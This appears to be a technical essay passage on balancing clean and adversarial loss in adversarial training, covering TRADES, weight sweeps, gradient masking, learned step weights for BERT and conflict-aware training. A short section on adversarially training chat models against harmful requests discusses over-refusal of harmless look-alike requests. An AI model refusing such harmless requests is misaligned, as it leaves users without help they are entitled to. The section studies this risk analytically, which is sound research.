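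ℓ(x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p ‖ p′), where KL(p ‖ p′) = sum over i of pᵢ log(pᵢ/pᵢ′)

Here p lists the class probabilities at x and p′ those at x + δ. (The original paper writes the weight as 1/λ.)

The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also train on unlabelled images. But the term also treats right and wrong predictions alike. If the model confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the term rewards it for keeping that prediction under attack, although the boundary error excludes images the model already misclassifies.

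### Why the second term starts at second order

With no perturbation, p′ = p and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, so it has a minimum at zero perturbation, and its gradient there is zero. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) used this argument for a similar penalty.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, give the direct calculation. Expanding log pᵢ′ around x gives a first-order term of −(sum of pᵢ∇log pᵢ)ᵀδ. Since pᵢ∇log pᵢ = ∇pᵢ, the sum in brackets is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the term is zero. The second-order term remains:

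KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½δᵀFδ, where F = sum over i of pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, taken here with respect to the input. It measures how strongly the predicted probabilities react to a small change in x. (Some papers swap the two arguments of the divergence, which changes only the third and higher orders.)

For a softmax classifier, F is the matrix W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, which appeared earlier as the Hessian of a ReLU network within one linear piece. So for perturbations that stay within one linear piece of such a network, the leading term of the TRADES penalty is exactly the curvature term of the adversarial loss, and the penalty has no clean-loss or slope term.

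The rank of F is at most the number of classes, as *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) notes, so finding its worst direction takes little computation. Under an ℓ2 budget, the quadratic approximation is largest along the top eigenvector of F, where it equals ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets that eigenvector from a matrix with one row per class. For CIFAR-10, this means decomposing a 10-by-10 matrix instead of one with 9.4 million entries.

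### Does the TRADES penalty contain the clean loss?

Zhu and colleagues say that it does, and conclude that the weight in TRADES can't balance the two goals precisely. For cross-entropy, an exact identity shows otherwise. Let Z be the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores, and let Δ again be the change in the scores. The loss rises by the change in Z minus yᵀΔ, where y marks the correct class. The divergence KL(p ‖ p′) works out to the change in Z minus pᵀΔ. Taking the difference gives

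ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + (p − y)ᵀΔ + KL(p ‖ p′)

This is You and Lee's exact equation with its last term identified as the divergence. The divergence is therefore the adversarial loss minus both the clean loss and the part that is linear in the scores.

The objection is slightly stronger against the formula in the original TRADES paper, which for several classes writes the second term as the cross-entropy between the two predictions. This cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, so for a clean prediction of 90% and 10%, the term is 0.325 even without a perturbation. But entropy isn't the clean loss, since it ignores the label, and Zhu and colleagues list the KL form in their comparison of methods. Changing the weight also changes clean accuracy, but this is equally true of their method.

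The identity also helps explain why TRADES needs such a large weight, usually 6 on CIFAR-10. With margin 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the adversarial loss of 0.4741 consists of a clean loss of 0.3133, a linear part of 0.1345 and a divergence of 0.0263. Six times the divergence is 0.158, almost exactly the full increase R of 0.161. The match is partly luck, because halving the budget ε cuts R by about half but the divergence by about three quarters, so matching R would then take a weight of about 12. The weight λ and the budget enter the TRADES objective as λε² to leading order, so we shouldn't expect a weight tuned at one budget to suit another.

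### Which way does the attack go?

Because the slope term is missing, δ and −δ give the same divergence to second order, so the attack has no basis for choosing a push towards the wrong class over a push towards the right one. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that in a logistic model the two divergences differ only at third order. In the example above, lowering the margin gives a divergence of 0.0263 and raising it gives 0.0226.

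The TRADES attack starts from a tiny random perturbation because the gradient at x is zero. In a linear two-class model, it then keeps moving in whichever direction it started, so about half of the attacks would make the model more confident in its answer. Training on them still helps, since flattening the output in one direction also flattens it in the other. Deep networks with many classes are less symmetric, but the problem may still affect images far from any boundary. The method of Wei and colleagues has a similar weakness because it uses the eigenvector with whatever sign the computation returns.

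High confidence is a problem here too, because it can make F small even where the model is not robust. Zhang and colleagues interpret a small F as a sign of a stable, robust region. In the margin-6 example, the quadratic ½δᵀFδ is 0.079, but the actual divergence is 2.105 and the attack succeeds.

They also measured the error of the quadratic approximation at 8/255 and called it negligible. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.00068 and the largest eigenvalue of F was 0.77. But the error should be compared with the divergence, which depends on the length of the perturbation as well as the eigenvalue. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 along the top eigenvector would give a divergence of about 0.0039, and an error of 0.00068 would be 18% of that. TRADES avoids the approximation error by computing the actual divergence at the attacked input.

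### A sweep of the TRADES weight

The original paper reports results for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. Each network was attacked with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The table shows seven of the weights. The last column gives the share of inputs that must be under attack before the increase in weight from the previous row reduces total harm, if all errors are equally harmful.

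| Weight | Clean | 20-step PGD | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 27% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 34% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 49% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 61% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 75% |

The first increases in the weight improve robustness a lot with little loss of clean accuracy, but later ones improve it very little. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39 points. On MNIST the weight barely affects clean accuracy, which falls from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range, while robust accuracy rises from 91.09% to 95.65%.

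The sweep stops at 5, so it doesn't include the well-known weight of 6. The paper used weights of 1 and 6 in its later experiments. There, a larger network reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with weight 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with weight 6.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, provide a more recent sweep that does include 6, with AutoAttack, on a mid-sized wide residual network.

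| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, weight 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |

A weight of 6 looks like a sensible choice in this table. It slightly beats PGD training on both clean accuracy and AutoAttack, and raising it to 9 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points while adding less than half a point of robustness. On a larger network, however, Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy over PGD training but lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy. So it isn't clear that TRADES reaches a better front than plain adversarial training, and it may mostly reach a different point on a similar front.

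### When TRADES overstates robustness

A sweep is only useful if its robust accuracies are accurate, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that PGD sometimes overestimates them. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with weight 3 and changed only the random seed. One run reached 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, which is a normal gap. Another reached 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's random search alone cut the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. A search that doesn't use gradients shouldn't lower accuracy nearly 17 points further than PGD does, so this is strong evidence of gradient masking.

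Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under the random search. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256 images, all ten runs with weight 1 were unstable, as were seven of ten with weight 3 and none with weight 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs with weight 1 was unstable, and none with weight 3 or 6. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 therefore seems fairly safe. In the table from Ye and colleagues, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is also smaller for TRADES than for PGD training.

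Another of their experiments, in which the learning rate fell during training, shows how badly this can mislead someone choosing a weight.

| Weight, CIFAR-100 | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

Weight 1 gives almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Under PGD, it is almost as robust as weight 6, and its clean accuracy is seven points higher, so choosing between them by PGD results would clearly favor weight 1.

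Li and colleagues attribute the instability to a conflict in how the divergence is used, since the attack is designed to increase it and the training step to reduce it. The network can settle where gradients no longer guide the attack effectively. In unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, and the gradient of the divergence term spiked while that of the clean loss stayed steady. This supports their explanation but doesn't show why low weights are worse. A low weight may allow the clean loss to increase confidence, which shrinks F and keeps the penalty from reflecting the remaining weaknesses.

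To fix this, they track a linear estimate of how much further the loss could rise from the point where the attack stopped. If the estimate gets too large, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With this change, average AutoAttack accuracy on the affected seeds rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in normal runs.

### What a weighted sum can miss

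Even with reliable measurements, sweeping the weight may not reveal every good compromise, as a small example in the TRADES paper shows. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stretches of length ε. A perfectly accurate classifier has no natural error but a boundary error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

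A classifier can compromise, for example by being accurate on the left half and constant on the right. But inputs exactly ε apart have opposite labels, so a classifier that gets both right must change its answer between them, and an attacker can then fool it on both. Natural error plus half the boundary error is therefore at least 50% for any classifier, and the best compromises lie on the straight line between the two extremes. The accurate classifier minimises natural error plus c times boundary error when c is below ½, and the constant one does when c is above ½. The solution jumps from one end of the front to the other at c = ½, the only value at which the best compromises tie with the extremes.

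If the front bulges the wrong way, a compromise can't even tie. Consider three models:

| Model | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 |

No model is better than B on both losses, so B is on the Pareto front. But A has the lowest weighted sum when λ is below about 0.27, and C has the lowest when λ is above that, so no weight selects B. Minimizing a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the front until it touches. The line touches A, C or both before it can reach B, which lies in a dent between them.

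Minimising adversarial loss subject to a clean loss of at most 0.30 selects B, even though a fixed weight doesn't. Dividing each loss by a target value and minimising the larger result can also select B.

For linear models with a convex loss, both average losses are convex in the parameters, so the front has no dents. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks. But B is less valuable than it looks, because picking A or C at random for each input gives an average clean loss of 0.25 and an average adversarial loss of at most 0.60, which is better than B. The adversarial bound holds because a single perturbation can't raise either model's loss more than the worst perturbation for that model. Someone who needs a single predictable model may still prefer B.

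The published sweep contains a possible dent. With weight 0.4, which the table above leaves out, the network reached 87.91% clean and 41.50% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy is about 0.7 points below the straight line between the results for 0.2 and 0.6, and the variation between runs is large enough to explain the gap. Even a real dent could appear in the sweep, because the weights apply to the training losses, and a front without dents in the losses can have them in the accuracies.

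### Choosing the weight in practice

Most researchers train one network for each of a few weights and compare them on validation images. Three changes would often make this comparison more informative. It should use an attack at least as varied as AutoAttack, for the reason Li and colleagues found. It should repeat the promising weights with several seeds, since clean accuracy at weight 3 varied by almost two points in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. It should also state how often attacks are likely, because the best weight depends on that rate as well as on the two accuracies. In the ResNet-18 sweep above, the best weight is about 1 at an attack rate of 30% and about 3 at a rate of 50%.

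A schedule changes the weight during training according to a plan, as in You and Lee's decreasing version of their bound. It still requires a sweep because it adds choices, such as the starting weight and how fast to change it.

Sweeps take a lot of computation, so some papers train a single model whose balance the user can adjust later without retraining. *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) points out that a network trained with a fixed λ and attack strength learns one fixed balance. A conditional model instead takes the desired balance as an additional input. This setting varies during training, and the loss weights clean and adversarial loss to match it. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) has the same goal.

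This is useful when the attack rate is unknown in advance or changes over time. The network is also less restricted to a single set of behaviours, since it can respond to the same image differently at different settings. But a model trained on weighted sums still has the limitations of those sums, and each setting needs its own robustness test because a network could be robust at one setting and mask its gradients at another.

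A mixing weight can also balance accuracy and robustness after training. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses one to combine the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one, which requires running both models. In one version, the robust classifier classifies many noisy copies of each input, which guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. More noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but lowers clean accuracy. Adjusting the noise and the mixing weight together keeps the combined classifier's clean accuracy constant while the guaranteed size grows.

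### Weights in language models

Weights that work for images don't carry over to text. Zhu and colleagues set the TRADES weight to 0.5 for BERT, which they describe as the best setting and which is a twelfth of the usual value for CIFAR-10. On SST-2, TRADES still lowered clean accuracy from 92.32% to 87.19% and raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 8.14% to 9.46%. It did much better on AG News, where clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack rose by 13.4. The λε² scaling may partly explain why the weights don't carry over, since a perturbation of an embedding has no natural equivalent of 8/255.

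Conversational models need a different second loss. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) perturb the embeddings of harmful requests and train the model to resist the attack. They add a separate loss on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

This changes what the weight does. The adversarial loss on a harmful request still expands into a clean loss plus slope and curvature terms, but here the clean loss measures how reliably the model refuses that request without an attack, not how well it answers ordinary questions. Shrinking the budget to zero would therefore still train the model to refuse, and only the usefulness loss would discourage it from refusing everything. A smaller weight is no longer equivalent to a smaller budget.

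The main risk is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A larger weight on usefulness may not reduce it much. If such requests make up 1% of the ordinary conversations, a model can refuse all of them and still do well on the other 99%, so the refusals barely raise the average loss. Adding more of these borderline requests to the usefulness data addresses over-refusal directly, and testing on them separately would show whether the chosen weight is high enough.

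## Can the weights on the attack steps be learned?

A fixed λ gives the whole increase in loss under attack a single weight. Zhu and colleagues instead give each attack step its own weight and adjust these weights during training. The idea comes from their split of the attacked loss into the clean loss and one squared perturbation per step. PGD and FreeLB weight these squared perturbations differently, so other weights might work better than either method's.

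### The step-weighted objective

Their objective is

J = ℓ(x) + (β/α)(w₁‖δ₁‖² + … + wₖ‖δₖ‖²), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1

The overall weight β sets the weight of the perturbation terms relative to the clean loss, which always has weight 1. The step weights wᵢ divide β among the steps. PGD corresponds to β = k with every wᵢ equal to 1/k. FreeLB corresponds to β = (k + 1)/2 with weights that fall from the first step to the last (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for k = 3).

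To avoid second derivatives, training replaces J with the loss at a single perturbed input:

Ĵ = ℓ(x + β(w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ))

With PGD's weights, the perturbation is the sum of the steps, and Ĵ is exactly the PGD loss. With FreeLB's weights, Ĵ only approximates the FreeLB loss. The perturbed input is the average of the points x₁, …, xₖ, so Ĵ is the loss at that average point, while FreeLB uses the average of the losses at the points. In the earlier worked example, where the loss is x²/2 and the attack takes three steps from x = 1 with α = 0.1, Ĵ is 0.736 and the FreeLB loss is 0.741.

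The proof that Ĵ equals J has a similar gap. It expands Ĵ one step at a time and replaces the gradient at each weighted point with δᵢ/α. But δᵢ/α is the gradient at a point on the unweighted path. The two points generally coincide only if every βwᵢ is 1, as in PGD. For other weights, Ĵ and J agree only to first order in α.

### How training updates the weights

For each batch, the algorithm runs the k attack steps, combines them using the current weights w, and computes the loss Ĵ at the resulting input. It then updates w to raise Ĵ and the model's parameters θ to lower it, since the stated goal is to minimise over θ the maximum of Ĵ over w.

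If x̂ is the perturbed input, the derivative of Ĵ with respect to wᵢ is β∇ℓ(x̂)ᵀδᵢ. The weight that increases most is therefore that of the step with the largest component along ∇ℓ(x̂), the direction in which the loss at x̂ rises fastest. This takes almost no extra computation, since the backward pass that updates θ can also compute ∇ℓ(x̂). All training examples share the same weights, so an attack with five steps has five weights to learn, of which only four are free.

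Zhu and colleagues initialize every weight to 1, although the weights are supposed to add up to 1. They don't say how training enforces this constraint. Dividing the weights by their sum would enforce it, and training would then start from PGD's equal weights. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, would do the same. *A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used a softmax to learn step sizes for attacks on image classifiers.

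If nothing enforced the constraint, the perturbation would start k times as large as PGD's and would probably keep growing, because raising all the weights together easily raises the loss. The method would then learn a larger attack rather than a better mix of steps. The published results make this extreme unlikely, since PGD training already fails to converge in the paper's experiments when the steps get too long. A sum that drifted somewhat above 1 would be much harder to notice.

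### Why the weights nearly cancel

Suppose each step is proportional to the gradient, as in the derivation. If α is small, the gradient hardly changes during the attack, so every step is close to αg. The combined perturbation is then

β(w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ) ≈ βαg(w₁ + … + wₖ) = βαg

and the step weights have disappeared. Moving weight from one step to another makes no difference if the steps are all the same.

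The steps differ only because the gradient changes along the way. By the time of step i, it has changed by about (i − 1)αHg. Let S = w₂ + 2w₃ + … + (k − 1)wₖ, the weighted average of the number of steps that came before. Then

Ĵ ≈ ℓ(x) + βα‖g‖² + βα²(S + β/2) · gᵀHg

with an error of order α³. The step weights therefore act only through curvature, and at this order only through the single number S. It is 0 if all the weight is on the first step, (k − 1)/2 for PGD and k − 1 if all the weight is on the last step.

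The split that motivated the method is too coarse to predict what the step weights do, because it dropped curvature terms of the same order, ½α²gᵀHg for each step. The corresponding curvature term in J is 2βα²S · gᵀHg, twice as large as in Ĵ.

In the worked example, the choice of w matters much less than the choice of β:

| Step weights | β | Perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first step | 3 | 0.300 | 0.845 |
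| Equal (PGD) | 3 | 0.331 | 0.886 |
| All on the last step | 3 | 0.363 | 0.929 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.221 | 0.745 |
| Equal | 4 | 0.441 | 1.039 |
| All set to 1, ignoring the constraint | 3 | 0.993 | 1.986 |

Moving all the weight from the first step to the last raises the loss by 0.084, but by only 0.018 when α = 0.05.

The cancellation is stronger for steps of fixed length. Their squared lengths are all equal, so w drops out of J completely. Changing w can still affect Ĵ by changing the perturbation's direction, but a small turn away from the gradient changes the loss only at third order, as in the earlier expansion of the worst case.

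β has the larger effect, but it isn't learned during training. Zhu and colleagues fix it at k when they extend PGD and at (k + 1)/2 when they extend FreeLB, and leave other values to future work. The balance between the clean and adversarial losses is still set by hand, through β and the step size, although they describe the method as putting learnable weights on the two losses.

This argument assumes short steps. In a real text model, the gradient may change direction sharply within a few steps. The weights could then matter more, but how much more has to be found by experiment.

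### Results on SST-2 and QNLI

Zhu and colleagues trained BERT-base on the film reviews and news articles from before (SST-2, IMDB and AG News) and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They added learned step weights to PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT. *TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) introduced TA-VAT, which allows larger perturbations on words with larger gradients and starts each word's perturbation from one stored during earlier batches.

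Three attacks altered the test sentences: TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019); TextBugger, which also misspells words; and BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements. The fourth test, AdvGLUE, is a fixed collection of adversarial examples for five language tasks, from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | AdvGLUE |
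|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.32% | 8.14% | 26.83% | 33.72% | 31.32% |
| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% | 32.22% | 35.21% | 39.13% |
| PGD, learned weights | 88.99% | 16.06% | 35.68% | 40.02% | 43.44% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% | 34.06% | 37.73% | 30.13% |
| FreeLB, learned weights | 91.63% | 15.69% | 38.73% | 41.22% | 38.53% |
| TA-VAT | 91.40% | 11.93% | 35.89% | 37.61% | 32.00% |
| TA-VAT, learned weights | 91.51% | 18.46% | 39.60% | 40.94% | 39.42% |

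Robust accuracy rises by 3 to 8 points in all twelve comparisons, and clean accuracy stays within 0.6 points of the original method. However, the PGD version still loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, and even the best model gets more than four fifths of the sentences wrong under TextFooler.

The SST-2 test uses 872 sentences, so PGD's gain under TextFooler amounts to 27 sentences. If we treat the two results as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifteen. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the larger gains for FreeLB and TA-VAT under the same attack.

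On QNLI, accuracy under TextFooler rises from 11.30% to 16.80% for PGD and from 14.40% to 16.60% for FreeLB. All three methods gain 7 to 8 points on AdvGLUE, but PGD's accuracy under BAE falls from 43.60% to 41.20%. The TA-VAT results on QNLI may be unreliable, because three of them (91.51%, 18.46% and 40.94%) are identical to figures in the last row of the SST-2 table, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

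### Other datasets and models

The gains mostly disappear on IMDB and AG News. Under TextFooler, two of the three methods get worse on both datasets:

| Method | IMDB, original | IMDB, learned weights | AG News, original | AG News, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.31% | 27.12% | 37.20% | 38.70% |
| FreeLB | 27.50% | 26.82% | 32.33% | 32.10% |
| TA-VAT | 27.40% | 25.70% | 39.70% | 37.26% |

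The average gain over all three attacks and both datasets is 0.6 points, and 6 of the 18 changes are negative. On IMDB, Flooding-X, a different defence that limits how far the training loss can fall, reached 34.50% under TextFooler, well above every version with learned weights.

Zhu and colleagues cite text length as an explanation here too, but AG News articles are barely longer than QNLI examples (an average of 40 words compared with 37), and the gains on QNLI are much larger.

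They also tried PGD with learned weights on two stronger models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using SST-2.

| Model | Training | Clean | TextFooler | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 95.07% | 6.19% | 39.50% |
| RoBERTa | PGD | 94.27% | 11.47% | 44.59% |
| RoBERTa | PGD, learned weights | 94.95% | 11.82% | 45.22% |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary | 95.99% | 12.60% | 55.41% |
| DeBERTa | PGD | 95.18% | 13.99% | 57.14% |
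| DeBERTa | PGD, learned weights | 95.76% | 14.50% | 67.34% |

The learned weights recover most of the clean accuracy that PGD loses, but under TextFooler the gains amount to only three or four more correctly classified sentences. DeBERTa's ten-point gain on AdvGLUE is hard to reconcile with its half-point gain under TextFooler, and I would want to see the AdvGLUE result repeated before relying on it.

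BERT reached 52.5% on SST-2 when trained on TextFooler's altered sentences using PGD with learned step weights. Two methods designed for such data, SemRoDe and ADPMIXUP, reached 40.2% and 67.9%, respectively. On QNLI, the three methods were much closer, at 45.3%, 39.7% and 44.2%. Without a result for plain PGD on the same data, we can't tell how much the step weights contributed.

### Step size and training time

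Zhu and colleagues also trained PGD on SST-2 with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.05, with and without learned weights. Longer steps made PGD more robust and less accurate on clean text. They plot both accuracies against step size, which compares the methods at equal step sizes. Plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy would be more informative, because it would show whether the learned weights improve the trade-off or have the same effect as a longer step.

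In another sweep, Zhu and colleagues kept kα at about 0.4 and varied the number of steps in plain PGD from two to seven. Robustness was highest with five or six steps. To first order the penalty is the same in all these runs, so the differences must come from curvature or the training process. Zhu and colleagues suspect that too many steps make the model overfit to the attacks used in training.

The reported extra training time is about 10%, but it depends on the base method. The table gives seconds per epoch with five attack steps.

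| Method | SST-2, original | SST-2, learned weights | QNLI, original | QNLI, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 902 | 912 | 4,123 | 4,237 |
| FreeLB | 781 | 920 | 3,122 | 3,745 |
| TA-VAT | 853 | 1,013 | 3,455 | 4,123 |

The increase is 1 to 3% for PGD and 18 to 20% for FreeLB and TA-VAT, which is roughly what the algorithm implies. PGD already makes a separate pass through the network at the final perturbed input, so the new method only changes where that input lies. FreeLB and TA-VAT collect their parameter gradients during the attack, so evaluating Ĵ adds a sixth pass to their five.

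### Learned weights or a larger perturbation?

Besides changing the step weights, the new version of FreeLB and TA-VAT replaces an average of losses with the loss at one point, and it can increase the total weight on the perturbation terms. The original FreeLB algorithm never trains on its last step, so its total for k steps is (k − 1)/2, or 2 with five steps. The version with learned weights uses β = 3.

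The mismatch is larger for TA-VAT. Li and Qiu average the parameter gradients over the steps as FreeLB does, which gives a total weight of 3 by FreeLB's published formula, or 2 without the last step. Zhu and colleagues set β = k = 5. TA-VAT's gain under TextFooler on SST-2, the largest of the three, therefore came with a perturbation term at roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times its original weight.

A larger perturbation can greatly improve robustness by itself. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, whose code Zhu and colleagues built on, raising PGD's perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, from 21.8% to 43.6%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.3%. So a gain in robustness without a loss of clean accuracy may not come from better step weights.

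The comparison with PGD is the cleanest, because with equal weights Ĵ is exactly the PGD loss. If training kept the sum of the weights at 1, the two methods differ only in their step weights. With BERT, the learned weights raised PGD's robust accuracy in 12 of 14 tests across the four datasets, by 2.3 points on average, and barely changed clean accuracy. This is encouraging, and a larger gain than the first-order argument would suggest. But Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. When Zhu, Cheng and colleagues repeated FreeLB with five seeds, its clean accuracy on a small language task had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and for some of the methods they compared it with, one run in five failed to converge. Robust accuracy may well vary more than clean accuracy.

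No experiment deliberately varies β either, but the tables may still allow a comparison. As the algorithm is written, PGD with learned weights and FreeLB with learned weights differ only in β, which is 5 for one and 3 for the other if k = 5. On SST-2, the smaller value gives 2.6 points more clean accuracy and only 0.4 points less accuracy under TextFooler. On QNLI, it gives 1.8 points more and 0.2 points less. If the code matches the algorithm, tuning β would probably improve the balance between clean accuracy and robustness more than learning w would.

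A direct test would compare training with equal weights, random weights that add up to 1, and learned weights, using the same β for all three. It would rescale the final perturbation to the same length in each case and repeat each run with several seeds. *DASH* (2025), which learns weights for combining several attacks on image classifiers, includes a random-weight control. Its attack fooled robust models more often with learned weights than with random, untrained ones, and changed the images less visibly. This supports learning weights for an attack, but doesn't show whether training on the attack makes a model more robust.

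For training, the better evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept every perturbation within a budget of 8/255 and averaged their results over five runs. Their method learns the kind and length of step to take for each image. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, it raised PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.04% to 48.36% but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.30% to 84.54%. With TRADES, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 55.03% and clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.54%.

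## Can the balance between clean and adversarial loss be learned?

Even when the step weights are learned, the main balance, between clean and adversarial loss, is still set by hand with a weight λ. Training can't learn λ by gradient descent on the same loss. The derivative of (1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × adversarial loss with respect to λ is R, the adversarial loss minus the clean loss. R is positive whenever the attack works, so descent lowers λ to zero, which leaves ordinary training. Ascent raises λ to one, which is plain adversarial training. A learned TRADES weight would also fall to zero under descent, because the divergence it multiplies is never negative.

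A penalty can keep λ away from zero, but then the penalty determines the balance. For example, adding −b log λ for some constant b makes λ = b/R the best weight. Someone still has to choose b, and the weight on robustness falls as the model becomes more vulnerable, which is probably the opposite of what anyone wants. So something outside the training loss has to define a good balance. Researchers have tried using the geometry of the gradients, held-out data, separate networks and the vulnerability of each example.

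### The shortest combined gradient

Let u be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the parameters θ, and v the gradient of the adversarial loss. Multiple-gradient descent, a standard method for minimising several losses at once, picks the λ that makes the combined gradient (1 − λ)u + λv as short as possible. Setting the derivative of its squared length to zero gives

λ = uᵀ(u − v)/‖u − v‖²

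with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. When λ lies strictly between the limits, the combined gradient has the same product with u as with v, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

Suppose u = (4, 0) and v = (−1, 1). Equal weights give (1.5, 0.5), whose dot product with v is −1, so the step lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss. The formula gives λ ≈ 0.77 and a combined gradient of about (0.15, 0.77), whose dot product with both u and v is about 0.62.

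If the shortest combination is zero, no step lowers both losses to first order, and the method stops. In the earlier one-parameter regression, the two gradients had opposite signs between θ = 0.73 and θ = 1, so the shortest combination is zero throughout that range. The starting point therefore determines where on the Pareto front the method stops. Training that starts at θ = 0 stops at 0.73, training that starts at 1.5 stops at 1, and training that starts at 0.9 never moves.

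The rule also gives more weight to the loss with the shorter gradient. If u and v are perpendicular, λ = ‖u‖²/(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), so a clean gradient one third as long as the adversarial one gives λ = 0.1. An ordinarily trained network at a minimum of its clean loss has u = 0 and hence λ = 0, so the method would leave it unchanged, with no robustness.

### Conflict-aware training

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that a fixed weight reaches poor compromises because the two gradients conflict. They measure the conflict by

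μ = ‖u‖ ‖v‖ (1 − cos(u, v))

In an earlier version of the paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that μ grows at most with the square of the budget. To first order in the perturbation, v = u + Jᵀδ, where J is again the table of derivatives of the input gradient with respect to θ. Expanding ‖v − u‖² and rearranging gives

μ = ½‖v − u‖² − ½(‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² ≤ ½‖Jᵀδ‖² ≤ ½σ²ε²

for an ℓ2 budget, where σ is the largest factor by which Jᵀ can stretch a perturbation. For an ℓ∞ budget and d input values, they give a bound proportional to d²ε². A perturbation in the box has a squared length of at most dε², though, so their bound is too loose by a factor of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

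A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the conflict itself grows. They also trained a linear classifier on two handwritten digits, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula, and μ did rise roughly with ε². But μ is a poor measure of conflict. Two gradients of length 10 at an angle of 60° give μ = 50, although a small gradient descent step on either loss lowers both, while two opposite gradients of length 1 give only μ = 2.

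The training rule compares the cosine between u and v, here called q, with a target c that the user chooses. If q is above c, the update uses the clean gradient u alone. Otherwise it uses v + su, with

s = (‖v‖/‖u‖) · ( c√(1 − q²)/√(1 − c²) − q )

This adds just enough of the clean gradient to raise the cosine between the update and u to c. If c = 0.8 and the gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, s is 1.33 and the weight on adversarial loss is λ = 0.43. If the cosine between the gradients is instead q = −0.5, s rises to 1.65 and λ falls to 0.38.

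Xue and colleagues describe the method as minimising the clean loss plus s times the adversarial loss. But their update multiplies the clean gradient by s, so the objective should be the adversarial loss plus s times the clean loss. They also say that a larger s puts more emphasis on clean loss, which matches the update rather than the stated formula.

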